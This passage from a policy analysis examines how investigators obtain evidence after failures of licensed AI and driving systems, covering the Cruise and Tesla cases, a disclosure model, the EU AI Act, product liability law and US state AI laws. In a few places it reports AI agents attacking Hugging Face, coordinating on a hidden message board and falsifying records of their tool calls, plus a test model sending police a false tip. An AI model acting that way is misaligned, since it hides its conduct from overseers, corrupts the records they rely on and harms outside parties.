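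China's standard took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to vehicles that can drive themselves under at least some conditions. It doesn't cover driver-assistance systems like the Autopilot at Williston, which need constant supervision. A separate notice from Chinese regulators in February 2025 made vehicle makers primarily responsible for the safety of their connected cars, including software updates. A car maker that licenses its driving system from a technology company therefore can't fulfill its own duty just by referring a regulator to that company.

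California's law is unusually clear about what happens when one company adds a driving system to another's car. The "manufacturer" of the autonomous technology is the vehicle maker if it installed the system, and otherwise the company that modified the car. The manufacturer must ensure that the car stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years.

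A comparable rule for AI would put the duty on the shop, or on the software firm that built its refund assistant. Either could keep the prompts, tool results and version name for every payment. But a car maker can require its supplier to build a recorder into a system before agreeing to buy it, while the shop can record only what the model provider's service returns, which may not include the exact software version.

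## Will the company that holds the evidence keep it and disclose it?

California requires companies to record and keep sensor data from self-driving cars that crash, but its regulators can still receive an incomplete account. A company decides separately whether to create a record, keep it and show it to anyone else, and a rule about one of these decisions may not cover the others.

### Creating, keeping and showing

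Companies create records mostly because the records are useful in daily work. An integrated developer gets the most from them, since it can use the same logs to repair its software and improve its model. A shop wants logs to answer complaints, such as a customer's claim that the refund assistant promised her money. A model provider records prompts mainly to catch misuse, and has less reason to record whether a shop's refunds were correct. Liability gives the shop a reason to keep a copy of the full prompt and a reason not to, because the copy could show that its instructions were right or that an employee mistyped the refund period, and nobody knows which before the failure.

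Records cost little to store, but hackers can steal them and opponents in a lawsuit can demand them. European data protection law also limits how long a company may keep personal data. Business customers often want their data deleted, so a provider can attract them by offering zero data retention, even though the deleted prompts might later have helped those customers. An integrated developer has no business customers negotiating over its logs, but it may have to delete chats when individual users ask.

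A company can usually read a record before deciding whether to disclose it. An integrated developer that publishes evidence of a fault has no supplier or customer to share the blame. It may still publish if it expects the truth to come out anyway. By the time OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

A model provider that admits a fault in a licensed model alarms every business using it. If the logs indicate that the shop's prompt was at fault instead, releasing them would clear the provider but could expose a customer's confidential data. The shop depends on the provider's service. OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma teddy bear after a consumer group reported on the toy, which may make other deployers reluctant to publish transcripts of their own failures.

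### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, developed its own driving software and operated the cars. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

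Cruise had the whole sequence on video. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what happened next, and the findings Cruise published show that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the following day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", expecting the officials to ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging.

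According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise's first two written reports also left out what the car did after it first stopped, although the form was supposed to include "post-crash details". Cruise filed the first after it had given the agency the full video on 3 October, and filed the second on 11 October. Its report on 3 November was the first to describe the dragging.

A state regulator waited longer for the video. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) describes a phone call on 3 October in which Cruise mentioned the collision but not the dragging. The commission asked for video on 5 October and received the full version on 19 October. Five days later, Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended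 the company's driverless permits the same day.

Three penalties followed:

- The California commission collected $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) explains as the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 and required regular reports on Cruise's operations and software updates. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.
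- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine that November. They agreed to defer the prosecution for three years if Cruise kept to its commitments.

The fines total about $2.1 million. The suspension and its aftermath probably cost Cruise much more, because the company stopped all its driving in the United States and its chief executive left.

It is less clear whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel did not find enough evidence of intent, and blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting news reports that Cruise's car had hit the woman first. But *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, says the company accepted responsibility for a charge that includes intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.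 The two accounts do not completely contradict each other, because Quinn Emanuel's finding mainly concerns the briefings, where Cruise tried to play the video, while the charge concerns the written report.

Cruise was an integrated developer, so it could find the technical cause without asking another company. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. An engineering firm that Cruise hired reached the same conclusion, and Cruise changed the software.

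NHTSA already had the video when it received the misleading report. A model provider could similarly hand over thousands of pages of logs without pointing out the one tool call that mattered. An investigator should therefore ask for a written account of the failure as well as the logs. The account may be wrong, but the investigator can check it against the logs and hold the company accountable for what it says.

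### The crash data Tesla could not find

Tesla told a court in *Benavides v. Tesla* that it did not have the evidence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside the SUV.

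The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes a missing "snapshot," the package of Autopilot data that a Tesla normally sends to the company after a crash. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video of what the system detected and commanded. Lawyers for Benavides Leon's family began asking for crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla searched its index for the car's identifiers, found camera footage and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

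The car's computer, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept, held a second copy. The plaintiffs obtained the computer in August 2024, and after a joint inspection that October their experts recovered the entire snapshot. They also found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. According to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025), a hacker known as greentheonly found the data in minutes while at a Starbucks near Miami airport, although the car's copy was marked for deletion. Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers since before the lawsuit began.

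The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused in April 2025. She called Tesla's failure negligent, but was not persuaded that the company had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data. Because the plaintiffs had the data three months before the trial, she ordered Tesla only to pay what the missing evidence had cost them, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

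The jury still heard about the missing data. In August 2025 it found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla owed $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, a total of $243 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). It had earlier rejected an offer to settle for $60 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla called the evidence about lost data irrelevant and said it had "led the jury astray". The verdict doesn't show how much that evidence influenced the jury.

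Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and records that the Chamber asked the court in July to overturn the verdict.

Tesla's mistaken statement might never have been discovered if the police had not had the computer. A shop that uses a hosted model has no comparable second copy of its prompts unless it saves one.

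Few such disputes reach a trial where the public can see the evidence. Tesla "quietly resolved" another suit over a fatal crash in 2023, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports.

### When does silence look like guilt?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why a company might reveal bad news without any duty to do so. Suppose an investigator scores evidence from 0 (damning) to 1 (exonerating), and every score is equally likely. Everyone knows the company has the evidence, and the company wants the investigator to think well of it. If companies always kept silent, the investigator would assume an average score of 0.5, so a company with anything better would gain by showing it. The silent companies would then average 0.25, so those with scores above 0.25 would show theirs too. This continues until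 companies show even very bad evidence, because the investigator would assume something worse if they kept silent.

In 1985, Ronald Dye added the possibility that the company has no evidence at all. The investigator can't distinguish a company that has nothing from one that is hiding something, so silence is safer for a company with bad news. If *p* is the probability that the company has the evidence, it will hide every score below a threshold *t* at which showing and hiding work out equally well:

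*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

The right-hand side is the average score the investigator should assume after silence. Companies with no evidence average ½, and those hiding evidence average *t*/2, since their scores lie between 0 and *t*. Rearranging gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

| Probability that the company has the evidence | It hides scores below | Has no evidence | Has evidence and hides it | Shows the evidence |
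|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 10% | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 1% | 9% | 90% |

More reliable record-keeping therefore makes companies less able to hide bad news, even if no law requires them to disclose it. A company that almost certainly has the evidence hides 9% of what it holds, compared with 41% for a company with an even chance of having it. Partial improvements in record-keeping help less, because they also give companies more evidence to hide. The overall chance that a company has evidence and hides it rises slightly between the first two rows, peaks at 25% when *p* is 0.75, and then falls.

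The shop can use this reasoning when it asks its model provider about the coat refund. If the provider normally stores prompts for 30 days, it probably still has them on day 10 and should explain any refusal to hand them over. On day 40, the shop could infer very little from the same refusal. In the Tesla case, the experts found that the car had sent the snapshot, which ruled out the innocent explanation that Tesla had never received it.

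The model depends on several assumptions that fail in real cases. It assumes that companies can't falsify evidence, but the airbag supplier Takata gave its customers altered test results. It also assumes that the investigator knows about the incident, has a good idea of *p* and understands whatever the company shows, which Cruise's regulators had trouble doing. Finally, it assumes that disclosure does the company no harm beyond what the evidence reveals about the failure, whereas a real company may keep silent to protect trade secrets or customers' privacy. Such reasons have much the same effect as a lower *p*, because they give the company an innocent explanation for silence.

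The model also assumes that *p* is fixed, although companies decide how much to record. If investigators judge silence correctly, a company's average score is ½ whatever *p* is, so it gains nothing on average from keeping better records. Even a small cost could lead it to keep fewer records. Requiring companies to create and keep records could therefore achieve much of what a disclosure rule would, but companies might not do this voluntarily.

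### How courts treat destroyed evidence

US federal courts can impose harsher measures on a party that destroys electronic records deliberately than on one that loses them carelessly. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party to a lawsuit loses electronic records it should have preserved, because it did not take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than needed to repair the harm. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party, or deciding the whole case against it.

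A company's duty to preserve records generally begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A host that deletes prompts after 30 days, before anyone has complained, usually hasn't broken any rule. The shop should therefore write to its provider on Monday morning, say that it expects a dispute and ask the provider to keep the weekend's records. Rule 37(e) is less useful when an injured person sues only the deployer, because the model provider is then not a party and the court can't use the rule to punish it for deleting its copy.

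In the Tesla case, Judge Bloom applied a different part of Rule 37, which covers disobeying orders to produce evidence, because the experts had recovered the data. Under that part, courts usually impose the most severe sanctions only for wilful or bad-faith conduct that has harmed the other side, and only if a milder sanction would not be enough. Another Florida judge, in a state court, did find that Tesla had acted with deliberate disregard. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that he had ordered the company in September and November 2023 to hand over testing documents. Tesla produced 123,000 pages in July 2025, four days before a hearing on the matter, and the judge imposed sanctions that October.

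Outsiders have difficulty proving what a company intended, particularly if the company also holds the records of who deleted what. A regulator may not have to prove intent. California's utilities commission can penalise a company for leaving out essential facts, whatever its intention, and Cruise settled with the commission for the maximum penalty.

### Do two companies check each other or blame each other?

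Licensing gives a second company a reason to dispute the first one's account. If the shop and the host both have the full prompt, the shop will want to disclose a record showing that the model was at fault, because that record clears the shop. Something similar happened after the Williston crash, when Mobileye publicly contradicted Tesla's explanation of why Autopilot had failed.

Each company can also blame something that only the other has records of. The developer of the sepsis-prediction algorithm, for example, blamed its customers' settings. If the provider blames the shop's software and the shop blames the model's training, an investigator needs evidence from both, and either company can prevent an explanation by withholding its evidence.

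Dye's model can be extended to compare these two situations. Assume that each company independently keeps a given record with probability *p*. Suppose first that both companies could hold a copy of the same record, and that whatever helps one hurts the other. If both have a copy, one of them will always disclose it. If only one has a copy, it will disclose the record only when the contents are favourable to it, which is half the time. Overall, the record reaches the investigator with probability *p*. If the explanation needs a different record from each company, and each decides as a single company would, the probability that the investigator gets both is the product of the two disclosure probabilities.

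| Probability that each company has its record | One company has the only copy | Both may have the same record | The investigator needs one record from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 68% | 90% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 99% | 81% |

The percentages depend on simple assumptions, but they show why both arguments can be right. Two companies check each other well when they hold copies of the same record, but they obstruct an investigation when each holds a different part of the explanation.

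The companies may also both want to keep the failure quiet. The shop doesn't want customers to know that its assistant pays out to anyone who insists, and the provider doesn't want other shops to know either. If they settle the matter privately, neither has much reason to publish its logs, and an investigator who never hears of the incident won't ask for them.

The shop can save its own copy of the full prompt and response so that the host doesn't have the only one, but it can't do this for the training records.

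## Which laws give investigators a right to evidence held by another company?

Neither EU nor US law gives the shop with the refund assistant a general right to see its model provider's training records. Regulators have stronger powers, especially in the EU, and an injured person can ask a court for evidence. But each of these options is available only for certain failures.

### A failure that the EU AI Act covers

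The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Refund assistants are not classed as high-risk, so showing how these duties work requires a more serious hypothetical case.

An ambulance service in an EU country uses software that reads transcripts of emergency calls and suggests how quickly to send help. A firm built the software on a language model it rents from an American provider, and began selling the software in January 2028. On 1 March 2028, a man calls about chest pain. The software gives him a low priority, the ambulance comes late, and his heart is permanently damaged.

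The Act classes the sorting of emergency calls as high-risk. The software firm is the system's "provider" under the Act, the ambulance service is its "deployer", and the American company is the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model.

The example is set in 2028 because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including emergency-call software, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on sale before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Lawyers may well argue about whether replacing the licensed model with a newer version is such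 a change.

Model providers' duties are already in force, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

### Logs "under their control"

An investigator would probably start with the logs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies spot risks and monitor how the system is working. The article lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd.

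Article 12 does not mention the full prompt, the model's reasoning or the exact model version. The firm behind the emergency-call software could therefore log only the time and assigned priority of each call and argue that it had complied. The investigator would then know that the software had made a mistake but have little chance of finding out why.

Articles 19 and 26 require the software firm and the ambulance service to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Many hosts keep prompts for only 30 days. However, the firm and the ambulance service only have to keep logs "under its control", a phrase the Act does not define. It clearly covers a copy on the software firm's own servers, but probably not prompts on a host's servers if the firm can neither download them nor stop the host from deleting them. Encrypted reasoning is harder to classify because the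 firm controls the file but cannot read it.

A national authority can ask the software firm for its logs under Article 21, with the same limit. None of these articles creates a separate duty for the host.

### What the model provider owes its customers

Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each component supplier. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. Car makers have similar interface agreements with their suppliers, but those are part of a voluntary standard.

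Because the software firm will have to investigate serious incidents, it could use Article 25 to ask for the model's version history, copies of stored prompts and access to the provider's engineers. But the article does not list any of these, so the firm has to negotiate for them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, may recommend contract terms, but companies don't have to use them. A small firm will probably have to accept the model provider's standard contract.

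Article 53 gives customers a more definite right. The provider of a general-purpose model must supply documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must explain what the model can and cannot do, how to integrate it, what type of data the provider trained it on, and where the data came from. This duty applies to ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones.

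The clothes shop may therefore be entitled to the documentation, depending on who built its assistant. If the shop built it for its own use, the shop is both provider and deployer under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act. If the shop bought the assistant from a software firm, the right belongs to that firm.

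This documentation describes the model in general, so it would contain nothing about the coat refund. It might include a known weakness in handling dates, which the shop could then test for. Providers of open-weight models are mostly exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a "systemic risk" under the Act.

The model provider must also prepare fuller documentation of how it trained and tested the model, but only for the AI Office and national authorities. A provider from outside the EU needs a representative in the EU who keeps a copy for 10 years. The documentation describes the training but does not include the training records.

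If the model provider fails to supply what it is required to, Article 89 lets the company that built on the model complain to the AI Office. The complaint may lead to an investigation, but it does not entitle the company to see what the AI Office finds.

### Reporting a serious incident

The man's heart damage counts as a serious incident under the Act because it is serious harm to health. The definition also covers deaths, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

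The ambulance service must tell the software firm immediately, and then the national authority. Under Article 73, the firm must send its own report once it has established that its system probably contributed, and no later than 15 days after either the firm or the ambulance service learned of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

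The firm must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This duty is the closest the Act comes to the quarantine that investigators imposed on the faulty Qantas unit. But the article does not place it on the model provider, which could update or retire the model in the same week. The firm could have prevented this only by negotiating a contract clause beforehand.

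Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027. It was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed.

Article 55 separately requires providers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to keep incident records for at least five years. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, says that OpenAI notified the EU about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation of such incidents.

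Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. If OpenAI's unreleased prototype had attacked without help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, OpenAI might have been able to argue that it had no duty to report the attack.

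### Why it matters whether one company made both parts

Article 75 treats integrated and licensed systems differently. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. If the American model provider had also written the emergency-call software, the AI Office would investigate both.

There are exceptions. National authorities still supervise some sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts, as well as regulated products. But the AI Office supervises any AI system that is part of a very large online platform, whoever made the model. It would have supervised Meta's support assistant on Instagram even if Meta had licensed the model from another company.

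For systems that it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to give access to the system, explain it, and keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance. Its inspectors can enter offices in the EU, copy records and put seals on them. A company that refuses an inspection can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. False or misleading answers can bring separate fines.

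In the ambulance case, two companies made the system, so a national authority supervises the software and the AI Office supervises only the model. The national authority can demand the software firm's documentation and the data it used to develop the system, and in some cases its source code. But the firm never had the model's training data. The AI Office can now order a company to retain data, but only for systems that the office supervises, which exclude this one.

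Article 75(3), which the amendments left unchanged, lets a national authority ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about a model if the authority can't complete its investigation of a high-risk system without it. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

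This is the clearest legal route from a licensed product to the model provider's records, but it has three weaknesses. It is open only to public authorities, and only for high-risk systems. The AI Office decides what is relevant, although the national authority may know more about the failure. It may also be too slow for short-lived records:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The software misjudges the call |
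| 6 March | The ambulance service notices and tells the software firm |
| 21 March | Last day for the firm's report to the authority |
| 31 March | The host deletes its 30-day copy of the prompt |
| 11 April | The authority gives up after three weeks of asking the model provider |
| 11 May | The AI Office's 30 days end |

Even an answer that arrived on time could come almost six weeks after the host had deleted the prompt. A national authority would have a better chance of obtaining the prompt if it acted as soon as it heard from the ambulance service.

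### The AI Office's powers over models

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a model provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check whether the provider is complying with the Act. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The office can use the model's API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to help.

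These powers could bring an investigator much closer to white-box access than a deployer normally gets, but they exist to check the model provider's compliance and to study large-scale risks. A provider could comply with every duty in the Act and still sell a model that misjudges one call about chest pain. A national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers for an investigation, but the Commission can refuse.

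The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office will have to choose its cases, and it might not investigate a single failure of a licensed product.

The ambulance service and the injured man would struggle to learn what the AI Office had found. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. In proceedings about systems it supervises, the AI Office must publish its decisions, but only the companies under investigation have a right to see its file. Even they may not be able to read all of it directly. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October under which model companies would see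 the file only through outside advisers.

### Evidence for injured people

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people their own right to evidence. It applies, through the national laws that implement it, to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, including software run on a remote server. A company that makes a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective. In the ambulance case, the man could sue the software firm for the product and the model provider for the component.

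Under Article 9 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

A disclosure order under Article 9 applies to "the defendant", so the evidence a claimant can get depends on whom he sues. If he sues only the software firm, he can get its logs and prompts, but not training records that the firm has never had. To use Article 9 against the model provider, he has to sue the provider too and show that a defect in the model is plausible. He may have to do this before he has seen any evidence of whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it.

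The directive partly compensates for this. If a defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that their explanation is likely. The defendant may rebut either presumption.

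The man could therefore win against the software firm without anyone having examined the model. The firm would then have a strong reason to look for the cause, because it could try to recover the money from the model provider. The directive provides for contracts that waive such claims only where the maker of the software component is a micro or small business, so that rule would not protect a large model provider. However, a presumption only settles who pays, so other ambulance services couldn't learn from it whether their software has the same fault.

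The directive can't help the clothes shop, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not money that a business has lost through wrong refunds.

The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let people ask a court for evidence about a high-risk system before deciding whom to sue. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. People who need evidence before a lawsuit still depend on national rules, which vary widely.

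### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 require "frontier developers", the companies that train the most powerful models, to report certain safety incidents to the state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

These laws therefore require the model provider to report. They impose no such duty on a clothes shop, ambulance service or software firm that rents a model, and give it no right to the provider's records.

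SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires a report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
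- a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit.

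GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. That is easy to understand for the first three kinds of event, since nobody was hurt. The fourth is more debatable, because OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board and falsified some records of their tool calls during a test designed to measure hacking, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. But for the incident to qualify, the state would also have had to conclude that this behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

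If 1,200 agents and a break-in at another company did not meet the threshold, hardly any failure of an ordinary licensed product will. The 340 wrong refunds certainly would not. The man's heart damage probably would not either, because the model did the task it was given, though badly.

### Reports without investigations

LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the three state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep.

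An incident report under SB 53 must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could provide all this on one page and then delete the transcripts without breaking the reporting rule. The law's record-keeping rule covers the full text of safety documents, which a developer must keep for five years if it blacks out parts before publishing.

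Illinois's annual audit might uncover poor record-keeping, but an auditor who arrives months after a failure can't recover logs the developer has already deleted.

The deadlines also depend on when the developer notices the failure. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline that ran from discovery would have allowed most of that delay. The deployer of a licensed model might notice a failure first, but the state laws do not require it to tell the model provider.

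Anyone, including a deployer, may report an incident to California's emergency office. But the state exempts these reports from public-records requests, so a shop that reported a failure could not use such a request to find out whether other shops had reported the same failure.

Apart from the state laws' requirements, companies must preserve evidence when they expect a lawsuit. State attorneys general can also use consumer-protection and privacy laws to investigate AI companies. Forkast describes a 42-state investigation into OpenAI's handling of data and a demand that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach. The gap LaRoche describes is therefore widest for failures that lead to neither a lawsuit nor an attorney general's investigation.

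### Federal guidance and a bill

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a guide to handling AI incidents. One of its ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, which Hoefer says includes keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did and analysing the root cause. The guidance is voluntary, but a developer that followed it would have much of what LaRoche finds missing from the state laws.

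The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it "may also apply to deployers". It recommends that they set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. A shop that suspects a fault in its model could then at least report it to someone at the model provider.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around limits set by its operator. Its examples include unauthorised payments. If the refund assistant ignored the 30-day limit on its own, that could count. If a customer had tricked it with hidden instructions, the guidance would not treat this as the primary cause of a control incident. The shop would therefore need to know the cause before classifying the failure, and it may need the model provider's help to find out.

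The guidance does not divide the evidence between companies. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists that division as future work, along with evidence collection. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

In October, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Congress has not passed a general law on the subject. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, is not law, and its title is about stopping AI systems.

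Stopping a system can destroy evidence, for example if staff shut down a server without saving its contents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements for stopping AI systems, and none fully explained what a company must preserve when it stops one.

### What a US lawsuit can reach

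The strongest American right to another company's evidence comes from Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a party to a federal lawsuit subpoena documents from a company it has not sued. An injured person could sue only the software firm and still demand records from the model provider. The EU's Product Liability Directive has no equivalent.

The company can object that the request is too burdensome or would reveal trade secrets, and the judge may narrow or cancel it. But access can be extensive, as it was for the plaintiffs' experts in the Toyota litigation.

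Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets someone involved in a foreign lawsuit ask an American federal court to order a person or company in its district to provide evidence, though the judge can refuse. The man with heart damage could use it to seek records from the model provider in California for a case in Europe, even if he had sued only the software firm.

The main drawbacks of a subpoena are time and money. One usually comes after someone has filed a lawsuit, which may be many months after the failure, and by then the host may have deleted the prompts. Few people would sue over one coat, and the shop's contract with its provider may require private arbitration, where subpoenas are harder to get.

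### The same emergency call in Europe and California

Suppose the ambulance case happens once in an EU country and once in California, with the same software firm and model provider. The software firm has saved the full prompts and answers. No special rules for medical devices apply.

| Evidence or step | EU, March 2028 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm's logs | Firm must keep those under its control for at least six months | No duty under SB 53; general duty once the firm expects a lawsuit |
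| First report | Ambulance service tells the firm and the authority; the firm reports within 15 days | Probably none |
| State of the software | Firm must inform the authority before altering it in ways that could hide the cause | General duty to preserve evidence |
| Host's copy of the prompt | May be gone after 30 days | May be gone after 30 days |
| Model version | Model provider may update or retire it, unless its contract forbids this | Same |
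| Information about the model | Authority can ask for it through the AI Office | Lawsuit and subpoena |
| Training records and internals | AI Office may examine the model; the injured man needs a court order | A judge decides how much the plaintiff's experts can see |

In the EU, the authority investigating a failure has fairly good access to the software firm's evidence. It hears about the failure within weeks and can get the logs to check whether the software passed the caller's words to the model correctly. If it did, the authority has to go through the AI Office to learn more. It may then receive documentation and test results, but Article 75(3) does not entitle it to re-run the call on the version that failed. If the model provider has already withdrawn that version, the authority may conclude that the model was probably at fault without learning why.

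In California, an investigation may never begin, because the authorities would probably receive no report and the man may not learn that software had set his priority. If he does find out and can afford to sue, his experts might eventually see more of the model than their European counterparts would. By then, the software firm's logs could be the only remaining record of the call, and the firm will have decided for itself whether they include the full prompt.

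## How can evidence be shared without exposing trade secrets and private data?

In the California case, the model provider would probably ask the judge to limit what the man's experts could see. It would have good reasons, and so would the ambulance service, whose logs describe people in medical emergencies.

### The case against sharing

Prompt logs contain whatever people typed. Deleting names often isn't enough to protect people's privacy, because a rare illness and the name of a small town can together identify a patient. One court case can also expose the chats of people who have nothing to do with it. In The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chats that users had deleted, and later to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

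Disclosing a trade secret cannot be undone. A rival who learns why a training method caused a fault also learns the method, and may save months of failed experiments.

A thief who copies a model's weights has the product itself and can strip out its safeguards. Every outside investigator with access gives thieves another target. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

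A frank account of a failure may also become the best evidence against the company that wrote it. Engineers who expect this will write less down, so the fault may go unfixed. But if the law kept such accounts out of court, injured people would find it harder to prove their claims.

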